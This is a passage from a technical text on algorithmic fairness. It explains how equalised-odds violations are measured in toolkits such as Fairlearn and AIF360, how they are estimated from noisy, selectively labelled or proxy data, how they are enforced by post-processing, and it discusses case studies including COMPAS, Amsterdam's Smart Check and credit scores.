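A predictor can satisfy criteria of this kind and still have a nonzero max-norm violation. Darlington's third definition of a fair test, the 1971 condition on correlations, is an example. With two groups and yes-or-no predictions, it is equivalent to requiring a weighted sum of the signed FPR and TPR gaps to be zero. Suppose one group has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80, the other has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.70, and there are equal numbers of people in each group and outcome class. The gaps of +0.10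 and −0.10 cancel, so the predictor passes, but it makes more false positives and more false negatives in the second group, and its max-norm violation is 0.10.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose one predictor has FPRs of 0.02 and 0.07 in two groups, and another has FPRs of 0.40 and 0.45. The gap is 0.05 for both, so each raises 50 more false alarms per 1,000 people with a negative outcome in the worse-off group than in the other. But the first predictor wrongly flags people in the worse-off group three and a half times as often, while the second does so only about an eighth more often.

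Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that ratios are the better choice unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They measure unfairness as one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger, which equals the difference divided by the larger rate. For the two predictors above, it is 0.71 and 0.11. The larger rate is at most 1, so the ratio measure is never smaller than the difference. Keeping the ratio measure below 0.05 therefore keeps the difference below 0.05 too, but the reverse does not hold.

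To see how much this matters in practice, Yeh and colleagues drew 1.5 million sets of random parameters for a logistic regression and calculated both the difference and the ratio, using COMPAS and a dataset of true and false political statements. For overall accuracy, the two measures rose almost together. For the FPR and FNR, the same difference could occur with a wide range of ratios. They also asked five teams who had recently published fairness research why they used differences, and all five said it was because earlier papers did.

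The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions. When ProPublica raised its COMPAS threshold to count only high scores, the gap in FPR narrowed while the ratio grew.

Ratios, however, exaggerate trivial differences when rates are very low. An FPR of 0.002 is double an FPR of 0.001 but means only one more false alarm per 1,000 people. Ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. In the four-group example, the lowest TPR is 85 per cent of the highest (0.70 against 0.82), while the lowest FNR is 60 per cent of the highest (0.18 against 0.30). The difference is 0.12 either way. Publishing each group's FPR and TPR avoids the choice between ratios and differences, since readers can then calculate whichever they need.

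### What Fairlearn and AIF360 compute

Two widely used open-source toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360 (AI Fairness 360, originally from IBM), each have a function called `equalized_odds_difference`, but the two functions can return very different values.

By default, the Fairlearn function returns the max-norm violation, which is 0.15 in the four-group example. The setting `method='between_groups'` subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest for both the FPR and the TPR, and `agg='worst_case'` takes the larger difference. Changing `agg` to `'mean'` gives their average, 0.135. Changing `method` to `'to_overall'` instead compares each group with the overall rate, as Agarwal and colleagues do, and gives 0.098 if the groups are of equal size. A companion function, `equalized_odds_ratio`, divides the lowest rate by the highest for the FPR and the TPR and, according to Fairlearn's documentation,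 returns the smaller ratio by default. Here that is 0.40, from the FPRs of 0.10 and 0.25. Because the function uses the TPR and not the FNR, it can make a large relative difference in missed cases look small. If a predictor misses 1 per cent of positive cases in one group and 5 per cent in another, the TPR ratio is still 0.96.

Fairlearn also trains models under an equalised-odds constraint, which always compares each group's rate with the overall rate. According to Fairlearn's *Mitigation*, the setting `difference_bound` limits how far apart the two may be. A model trained with a bound of 0.01 can therefore meet its constraint on the training data and still score 0.02 on Fairlearn's default metric.

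AIF360's `equalized_odds_difference` compares the error rates of the privileged and unprivileged groups, as defined by the user, rather than finding the two groups that are furthest apart. With only two groups, the result is the max-norm violation, but with four it depends on how the user divides them. The toolkit also has `average_abs_odds_difference`, which averages the absolute gaps in FPR and TPR, and `average_odds_difference`, which averages the signed gaps. The table shows all three measures for the four-group example, with one group treated as privileged, the other three pooled, and equal numbers of people in every group and outcome class.

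| Privileged group | Larger absolute gap | Average absolute gap | Average signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.070 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| D | 0.130 | 0.095 | −0.095 |

With group B as the privileged group, the predictor appears to very nearly satisfy equalised odds, because pooling the other three groups averages out most of their differences. None of the four choices of privileged group gives the full 0.15.

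Another problem with the signed average is that a positive gap in one error rate can cancel a negative gap in the other. According to the AIF360 documentation, a value of 0 "indicates equality of odds", but the groups at (0.10, 0.80) and (0.20, 0.70) also produce 0. The sign does show which side receives more positive predictions on average among people with the same outcome, which the max-norm violation does not.

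Contributors discussed this problem in Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, the proposal that led to the `'mean'` setting. One was "very surprised" that the other toolkit let the gaps cancel, since the point of separating the FPR from the TPR is to keep them apart. The contributors took absolute values before averaging, but one still worried that a very low FPR could make up for a very high FNR, and generally advised computing the two rates separately.

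The names of the averages are also easy to confuse. In the version of AIF360 that works with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the average of absolute gaps is called `average_odds_error`. The function named `average_odds_difference` still returns the signed average, and assumes the privileged group is coded 1 unless the user specifies otherwise. A published "average odds difference" is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with the formula or function used to compute it.

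## Estimating the violation from imperfect data

Calculating the max-norm violation exactly requires every group's true error rates. In practice, an auditor has only a sample of people. Some of their outcomes may be wrong or missing, and their race or sex may be unrecorded. Each of these problems can make a violation appear where none exists or hide a real one.

### Why chance inflates the largest gap

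Suppose a predictor has a true TPR of 0.8 in each of four groups, so the true gap is zero. An auditor tests it on 100 people with a positive outcome from each group. The standard error of each measured TPR, meaning the typical size of its chance deviation from the true value, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. Some measured TPRs will be above 0.8 and others below, and the measured gap, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest, will be about 0.08 on average.

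The problem grows with the number of groups, as these figures show for groups with 100 positive cases each and no true difference in TPR.

| Number of groups | Average measured TPR range | Range that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Taking the larger of the TPR and FPR ranges adds to the bias. If the four groups also have 100 negative cases each and a true FPR of 0.2, the average estimated violation is about 0.10. The bias falls slowly with more data, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Reducing the average TPR range for four groups to 0.01 would take about 6,800 positive cases per group.

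The bias is always upward. The highest measured rate in a sample is at least the measured rate of the group whose true rate is highest, so on average it is at least that group's true rate. By the same reasoning, the lowest measured rate is on average no higher than the lowest true rate. The measured range is therefore, on average, at least as wide as the true one. The bias is largest when the groups' true rates are equal, which is also when a false alarm is most misleading.

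In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summary measures they tried, including the range and the largest deviation from the average, overstated the true differences. They point out that this distorts comparisons between attributes. If the groups within each attribute are equal in size, a model whose performance varies as much across 15 age groups as across 40 languages will seem to vary more across languages. A developer might then sacrifice accuracy to correct a disparity that is mostly noise.

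### Intervals, corrections and minimum group sizes

The bootstrap is a common way to express uncertainty. The auditor draws a new sample from the observed people, with replacement, recalculates the measure, and repeats this hundreds of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form an interval. For measures of disparity, however, the plain bootstrap makes the bias worse, because the observed rates already differ by chance and resampling adds more chance differences. In the four-group example, the average TPR range across bootstrap samples is about 0.12, although the true range is zero.

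Lum and colleagues propose measuring disparity by the variance of the group rates, because the bias of the variance has an exact formula. On average, the measured variance exceeds the true variance by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors, so one can subtract an estimate of that amount. Their "double-corrected" estimate subtracts roughly twice as much from bootstrap samples, because the original sampling and the resampling both add noise. They tested it in simulations of 5,000 people in 100 groups of equal size, repeating each simulation 1,000 times and counting how often a 95 per cent interval contained the true variance.

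| | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups truly equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Groups truly different | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues used American census records from 1994 to train a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The oldest of eight age groups made up 0.1 per cent of the test set, or about 15 people. Without correction, the intervals for the variance in TPR excluded zero for both race and age, which suggested clear disparities. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data could not rule out equal TPRs.

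The variance also differs from the max-norm violation in that it does not limit the gap between any two groups. Lum and colleagues derive no equivalent correction for the range, but an auditor who wants to keep the range can at least compare it with the range expected by chance, as in the right-hand column of the first table.

An audit's conclusion also depends on the hypothesis it tests. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies a model as fair if the confidence intervals for the groups' disparities contain zero, and flags a group only when there is evidence that its disparity exceeds a chosen tolerance. When data are scarce, such a certificate is weak evidence of fairness, because a wide interval easily contains zero. To show that a violation is at most 0.05, an auditor needs an interval whose upper end is below 0.05.

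Some auditors leave out groups below a minimum size. That removes the noisiest rates, but Lum and colleagues warn that it may further marginalise people who are already marginalised. The minimum should apply to each outcome class, not the whole group. A group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 2 per cent has only 20 positive cases, so a TPR of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.09.

### Auditing with few labels

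Outcomes often take a lot of work to establish. Labelling one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes and several clinicians, while the predictor can score thousands of other patients with almost no effort. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes a method called Infairness that uses both labelled and unlabelled records. Within each group, the auditor uses the labelled patients to fit a model of the chance that a patient has the condition, given the predictor's score and facts such as age and insurance type. The auditor then applies this model to every unlabelled patient. If the estimated chances add up to 100 across a group, and to 80 across the patients the predictor flagged in that group, the estimated TPR is 0.80.

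The imputation model may be wrong, so Gao and Gronsbell include the score and the yes-or-no prediction among its inputs. The fitted probabilities then match the recorded outcomes on average, both across a group and among its flagged members, so the estimated TPR approaches the true value as labels accumulate, even if the model has the wrong form. Beta calibration, an earlier method, lacks this protection. In a simulation that broke its assumptions, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true TPR gap only about 70 per cent of the time with 400 labels and less than 40 per cent of the time with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

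Gao and Gronsbell audited a model that detects depression from the discharge summaries of critical-care patients in Boston. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Infairness cut the variance of the estimated TPR and FPR gaps by at least 43.5 per cent, compared with using the labelled patients alone. They found no statistically significant difference between white and non-white patients. The method requires the labelled patients to be a random sample, and so far it compares only two groups. For more than two groups, Gao and Gronsbell point to a bootstrap method that John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès published in 2024, which bounds all the disparities jointly.

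*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) searches interactively for the largest disparity between any two of many groups. It keeps the sign of the gap, so the result shows which group the model favours. However, it audits demographic parity, which requires no outcome labels.

### Intersecting subgroups

A predictor can have equal error rates by race and by sex and still treat combinations of the two very differently. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, where the outcome is unrelated to either. The classifier flags every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. Men, women, Black people and white people all have an FPR and a TPR of 50 per cent, so the violation is zero by race and by sex, but it is 1 across the four combinations.

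Checking every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, many with hardly anyone in them, and the maximum violation over such small groups would be mostly noise. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used, some groups defined by race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one.

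Kearns and colleagues therefore weight each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size. For false positives, they multiply the gap between a subgroup's FPR and the overall FPR by the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and have a negative outcome. The product must not exceed a tolerance γ for any subgroup. If γ is 0.005, a subgroup with 20 per cent of the population in its negative class fails with an FPR gap of 0.03, because the product is 0.006, while a subgroup with 1 per cent passes with a gap of 0.40.

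This gives up the protection for small groups that was Woodworth and colleagues' reason for comparing rates instead of population shares, but it lets the auditor reliably estimate the measure for a very large number of subgroups at once. The sample size needed depends on how complex the rules defining the subgroups are. For combinations of yes-or-no attributes, it grows in proportion to the number of attributes, not the number of combinations.

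Finding the worst-treated subgroup remains computationally hard. If a classifier wrongly flags members of some subgroup unusually often, membership of that subgroup helps to predict who is flagged among people with a negative outcome. Searching for an unfairly treated subgroup therefore amounts to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes. Kearns and colleagues prove the two problems equivalent and conclude, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Ordinary learning methods often work anyway. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for unfair subgroups across 18 protected attributes in a dataset on American communities and crime. Such a search can find evidence of a disparity in the data, but a failed search does not prove that there is none.

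No predictor that makes mistakes can have equal error rates in every possible subgroup, because the people it misclassifies form a subgroup. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of subgroup to consider.

### Outcomes recorded wrongly

Errors in the recorded outcomes can produce a gap by themselves. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a base rate of 0.5, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. One group's records are accurate, but the other's contain one of two kinds of error, which occur regardless of the prediction.

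| | Accurate records | 20% of negatives recorded as positive | 20% of positives recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| Flagged among them | 400 | 420 | 320 |
| Measured TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Recorded negatives | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| Flagged among them | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Measured FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Recording negatives as positives adds 100 people to the positive class, and the predictor flags only 20 of them, so the measured TPR falls to 0.70. The measured FPR does not change, because the errors remove flagged and unflagged people from the negative class in equal proportion. Either error produces a violation of 0.10 where the true violation is zero. Such errors can also conceal a disparity. If the accurately recorded group had a true TPR of 0.70, the measured gap would disappear. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows more generally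 that, when negatives are recorded as positives, thresholds that equalise FPRs on the faulty data also equalise the true FPRs, but thresholds that equalise the measured TPRs do not equalise the true ones.

Criminal justice data are more likely to record positives as negatives than the reverse, because many offenders are never arrested. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites evidence that unequal policing has little effect on arrests for violent crime but a large effect on arrests for drug offences. White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

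Fogliato and colleagues calculate how far such hidden offending could alter the COMPAS results. For simplicity, they assume that no arrests are false and that the records for Black defendants are accurate. A share α of white defendants reoffended without being caught. Let p₀₁ be the share of white defendants flagged but not rearrested, and p₀₀ the share neither flagged nor rearrested. The true FPR for white defendants must then satisfy

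(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α).

The lower limit applies if COMPAS flagged all the hidden reoffenders, and the upper limit if it flagged none. The FNR has a similar pair of limits.

The disparity in error rates would remain even if Black and white defendants really reoffended equally often. Setting α to 0.12 makes the rates of reoffending equal. With ProPublica's counts, the white FPR is then between 0.05 and 0.29, against 0.45 for Black defendants, and the white FNR is between 0.37 and 0.60, against 0.28. The max-norm violation is between 0.24 and 0.40, depending on which white defendants are the hidden reoffenders, so it is always higher than the 0.21 calculated from recorded arrests.

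The finding that COMPAS scores were about equally calibrated by race is fragile too. Fogliato and colleagues show that COMPAS would fail a standard test of calibration if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without it appearing in the data.

Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Predicting something closer to medical need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Comparing the groups' error rates in predicting cost would not have revealed this.

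### Outcomes seen only for people selected

A refused loan applicant cannot default, so a lender learns outcomes only for the people it approves. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) discuss this "selective labels problem" in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* and warn that evaluating a model only on people selected in the past can be highly misleading.

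In the extreme case, a lender approves exactly the applicants its model predicts will repay, so everyone with a known outcome has a positive prediction. The measured TPR and FPR are then both 1 in every group, so the measured violation is zero however unfair the model is.

Testing a new model on an old lender's customers is more workable but can still give a wrong estimate of the violation. Suppose 500 people in each of two groups would repay, and the new model would approve 400 of them in each group. The old lender approved everyone in one group, so the measured TPR there is 0.80. In the other group, it approved only the 300 most obviously creditworthy of the 500, and the new model would approve 285 of those. The measured TPR there is 0.95, which gives a gap of 0.15 even though the true TPR is 0.80 in both groups.

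Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Coston and colleagues use a form that estimates the chance of repayment from the features of approved applicants and extrapolates to those refused. It works only if approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features would have repaid equally often. If a loan officer turned people away for good but unrecorded reasons, the estimates will be too optimistic. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also uses a model to impute the unseen outcomes, since a measure based only on accepted people misses any disparity among those rejected.

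*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) replaces the assumption with a limit on how much the average outcome could differ between selected and unselected people with the same features. The auditor chooses this limit and calculates the lowest and highest error rates consistent with it. The range between them widens as the auditor allows for a larger difference. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because comparisons between groups may be invalid under selection bias unless the auditor specifies how the selection worked (*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

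Past selection can also keep fairness adjustments from working. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that if a prejudiced policy determined who entered the data, a new policy adjusted to be fair on those data will reproduce the same prejudices when applied to the whole population.

### Missing group labels

American lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Regulators and researchers therefore often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address using census data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

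Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such information generally cannot determine the gap in TPR or FPR. The lender's data link decisions and outcomes to addresses, and the census links addresses to race, but neither links decisions to race within an address. Suppose a postcode has 100 applicants who would repay, 50 from each of two groups, and the lender approves 80 of them. The lender may have approved all 50 from the first group and 30 from the second, giving TPRs of 1.0 and 0.6, or the other way round, so the gap can be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4. This uncertainty would disappear if everyone in the postcode belonged to one group.

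Kallus and colleagues calculate the narrowest range of gaps consistent with the two datasets. They tested the method on data that recorded race, so they could check the answers. For mortgage approvals, with county and income as the proxies, the ranges for demographic parity contained the true values but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero.

Stronger proxies gave clearer results. In a study of 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, the positive outcome was needing a high dose. Genetic markers related to both race and dose showed that the dosing algorithm had a lower TPR for Asian patients than for others. The direction of the gap between Black and white patients remained unclear, even when the patients' other medications were added to the proxies. A single figure calculated from imputed race would not have shown that uncertainty.

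### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, and found that parity in testing did not last in live use. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model, Smart Check, on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features that excluded gender, nationality and age. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, so the city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful flags evenly.

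According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the city's results, the city measured this burden by the "false positive share" rather than the FPR. This share is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group. It equals the FPR multiplied by one minus the base rate, so two groups with different base rates can have equal shares but unequal FPRs. The figures for the original model show how much the choice of measure matters. The TPRs are calculated from the other figures.

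| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 59% |

The gap is 4 percentage points on the city's measure and 18 on the FPR, which makes the max-norm violation 0.18.

The original model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. In response, the city reweighted the training data. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave less weight to those from applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those from applicants with Western ones. Among the rest, it did the opposite. In tests, the false positive shares by nationality became almost equal. But the gap in FPR grew between full-time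 parents and other applicants, a comparison the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model might still discriminate against intersecting groups, such as women with a migration background.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original pattern. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that merited investigation.

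Lighthouse Reports could not easily attribute the deterioration to a single cause, but several of the problems described above were present. The training data came from people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the ordinary welfare population. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Chance may also have contributed. If, for example, 800 women and 800 men had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

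Amsterdam ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Applications went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis.

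## How a predictor is adjusted to equalise error rates

A developer can bring a predictor closer to equalised odds after training or during it. Post-processing changes the trained model's thresholds or outputs by group, without changing the model itself. In-processing trains the model under the constraint that its error rates be equal across groups. A developer can also alter the training data beforehand, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted its past investigations, but Xian and Zhao (2024) point out in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* that changing the data does not generally guarantee a fair model.

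Hardt and colleagues proposed post-processing in the paper that introduced equalised odds. To set it up, a developer needs only aggregate counts for each combination of prediction, outcome and group. Each decision after that requires only the model's original output and the person's group.

### The error rates each group can reach

Suppose the model gives only yes-or-no predictions. For each group, post-processing then has two settings. One is the probability k of keeping a positive prediction, and the other is the probability t of turning a negative prediction positive. The group's new error rates are

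new FPR = k × FPR + t × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = k × TPR + t × (1 − TPR).

Keeping every prediction (k = 1, t = 0) leaves the group at its original point on the ROC plot. Reversing every prediction moves it to (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR). Flagging nobody gives (0, 0), and flagging everybody gives (1, 1). Intermediate settings give every other point in the four-sided region with these four points as corners, and no setting gives a point outside it.

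Equalised odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where their regions overlap. The overlap always includes the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where predictions are unrelated to outcomes. It normally also includes points more useful than those on the diagonal, which is consistent with Tang and Zhang's result on randomised predictors.

The remaining task is to find the point in the overlap with the lowest expected loss:

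loss = (cost of a false positive) × Pr(Y = 0) × FPR + (cost of a false negative) × Pr(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR).

With two groups there are four unknowns, a k and a t for each group. The loss and the constraints are linear in these unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly and exactly. It always has an optimal solution at a corner of the permitted region.

### A worked case

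Group A has an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.80. Group B has an FPR of 0.20 and a TPR of 0.70, so the predictor is worse for B on both rates. B cannot reach A's point because the highest TPR available to B at an FPR of 0.10 is 0.35, which comes from keeping a random half of its positive predictions. B's whole region lies inside A's, so A can reach B's point.

The corners of the overlap worth considering are therefore (0, 0), (0.20, 0.70) and (1, 1). If both errors are equally bad and the two outcomes are equally common, B's point is the best of the three, with an error rate of 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the other two. It remains the best while the total weight on false positives is between 0.375 and 3.5 times the weight on false negatives. Outside that range, the best way to satisfy equalised odds is to flag everybody or nobody.

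B's predictions stay as they are. To move A to B's point, the developer solves

0.10k + 0.90t = 0.20

0.80k + 0.20t = 0.70,

which gives k = 0.843 and t = 0.129. The new predictor keeps 84.3 per cent of A's positive predictions and turns 12.9 per cent of its negative ones positive, choosing at random in both cases. If group A has 1,000 people with each outcome, the effect is as follows.

| Group A | Flagged before | Still flagged | Newly flagged | Flagged after |
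|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive outcome (1,000) | 800 | 674 | 26 | 700 |
| Negative outcome (1,000) | 100 | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The adjustment changes the predictions for about 283 people in group A. About 241 correct predictions become wrong and 41 wrong ones become correct. A's accuracy falls from 85 to 75 per cent, and B's stays at 75 per cent. Equalised odds now holds exactly, but A is worse off and B has gained nothing, a pattern critics call levelling down.

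### Scores and randomised thresholds

Most models produce a score, which gives post-processing more options than a yes-or-no prediction does. Each threshold puts a group at one point on its ROC curve. By choosing at random between two thresholds, the developer can also reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. The region available to a group is therefore the convex hull of its ROC curve, which is the area between the curve and the diagonal, with any dips in the curve filled in.

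The points that satisfy equalised odds are again those in every group's region. At each FPR, the upper edge of this overlap is the lowest of the groups' curves, so the group that the model predicts worst limits the true positive rate for every group.

Equalising error rates may require randomness. Suppose the best point in the overlap is (0.25, 0.75), which lies on group B's curve. B can reach it with a single threshold. Group A's curve runs above that point, so no single threshold gives A that pair of error rates. But if a high threshold puts A at (0.10, 0.60) and a low one puts it at (0.40, 0.90), using each half the time gives A average rates of (0.25, 0.75). Everyone in A above the high threshold then gets a positive prediction, everyone below the low threshold gets a negative one, and a coin toss decides for those in between, who make up 30 per cent of the people in A with each outcome.

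Equal opportunity does not need this device, because the groups must have the same TPR but can have different FPRs. If the ROC curves are continuous, each group has a threshold that gives the required TPR.

The objections to randomness are practical as well as moral. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, observe that a lender who tosses a coin once for each applicant seems capricious, while one who tosses it for each new application invites people to keep applying until they succeed. Xian and Zhao note that two people with identical features can receive different predictions, which may seem unfair to them. Tang and Zhang worry that people may eventually replace the random predictions with fixed ones, which would generally break equalised odds again.

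### How a tolerance can remove the need for randomness

If small differences in error rates are acceptable, the groups no longer have to share a point. Cruz and Hardt turned this into a linear program for r-relaxed equalised odds, where r is the largest permitted max-norm violation. Each group s has its own point γ(s), made up of its FPR and TPR. The program minimises the same expected loss as before, except that the overall FPR and TPR are now averages of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the people with the relevant outcome. There are two kinds of constraint:

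- γ(s) lies in the convex hull of group s's ROC curve, for every group s
- ‖γ(a) − γ(b)‖∞ ≤ r, for every pair of groups a and b

The max-norm constraint is linear because it only limits the difference in each rate between any two groups to at most r in either direction. With four groups, there are eight unknowns and six pairs of groups, and each pair contributes four inequalities. Hulls calculated from a finite sample are polygons, so they too can be written as linear inequalities. Setting r to 0 restores strict equalised odds, in which all groups share one point.

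In the worked case, where both kinds of error count equally and both outcomes are equally common, a tolerance of 0.05 means group A needs to move only halfway, to (0.15, 0.75). The predictor then keeps 92.1 per cent of A's positive predictions and turns 6.4 per cent of its negative ones positive, which is half as many random changes as exact equalisation requires. With a tolerance of 0.10, it makes no changes, because the original violation was 0.10.

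With a score, a smaller tolerance can be enough to remove the randomness. In the example with two thresholds, suppose another of group A's thresholds gives (0.21, 0.79). Both rates are within 0.04 of B's, so with r = 0.05 each group can have a single fixed threshold. A's error rates are also better than they were under the coin toss. Cruz and Hardt give a similar example, in which the strict solution randomises and the solution with r = 0.05 does not. A group needs random decisions when its assigned point is off its ROC curve. A tolerance allows the point to move back towards the curve, but a point on a straight edge that bridges a dip or gap in the curve still requires randomising between two thresholds.

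As the tolerance grows, a person's prediction can change back and forth, rather than changing at most once from the prediction under strict fairness to the prediction without any constraint. Nachum and Jiang show this for demographic parity, using an example with two groups and an imperfect score. Under strict parity, both groups have a threshold of 0.25, so a member of the first group with a score of 0.1 is rejected. A tolerance of 0.2 lowers that group's threshold to 0.05, and the same person is accepted. A tolerance of 0.5 raises it to 0.75, and the person is rejected again.

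Nachum and Jiang found similar reversals for demographic parity and equal opportunity in real data, including COMPAS. They also proved that post-processing avoids these reversals if the score is the best possible and the thresholds can be random. Using a tolerance to remove the randomness violates the second condition, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues estimated what each fairness criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and the data covered four racial groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and Black. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. Not defaulting was the positive outcome.

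A common cut-off for the best loan rates was a score of 620, which corresponded to a non-default rate of 82 per cent. Hardt and colleagues assumed that the lender breaks even at that rate, so lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would repay. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each rule.

| Rule | What the lender equalises | Share of maximum profit |
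|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing: each group's threshold is where 82% of its members do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The approval rate among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The overall approval rate | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but it left Black applicants who would not default much less likely to get a loan than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity removed that gap but cost the lender 7.2 per cent of the maximum profit, and equalised odds cost 19.8 per cent.

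Equalised odds costs the lender more than equal opportunity does because the lender can no longer benefit from predicting some groups better than others. The scores predicted default most accurately for white applicants. Under equal opportunity, each group stays on its own ROC curve, so the lender can still use this accuracy to refuse more of the white defaulters. Under equalised odds, all four groups have to be at a single point on or below every curve, so the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the hardest group. The lender also becomes more cautious, so non-defaulters in every group are slightly less likely to get a loan.

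Hardt and colleagues see this cost as part of the incentive to invest in better prediction. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, because few of its customers are in that group. Under equalised odds, poor predictions for that group reduce profits from all customers.

The percentages depend on which defaults are counted. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because the higher rate made the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. At a score of 620, the chance of default was about 2 per cent on an individual new loan, compared with 18 per cent on any account. The percentages also depend on the ratio of the two costs, and the study shows that the profit shares change with the break-even rate.

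### When post-processing is close to the best possible

Post-processing uses only the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that it still does as well as a method that can use every feature if the score is the best possible one, meaning the true probability of a positive outcome given all of a person's features and their group.

The proof starts with any predictor that satisfies equalised odds and replaces each person's prediction with the prediction for the features of a randomly chosen person who has the same group and the same ideal score. The ideal score already contains everything that the features reveal about the outcome, so this replacement doesn't change the joint distribution of predictions, outcomes and groups. The error rates and the expected loss therefore stay the same. The new predictor depends only on the score and the group, so post-processing could have produced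 it.

Real scores are only approximations. For losses between 0 and 1, the near-optimality theorem states that post-processing a score R̂ can give an equalised-odds predictor with

expected loss ≤ (lowest expected loss under equalised odds) + 2√2 × d(R̂, R*),

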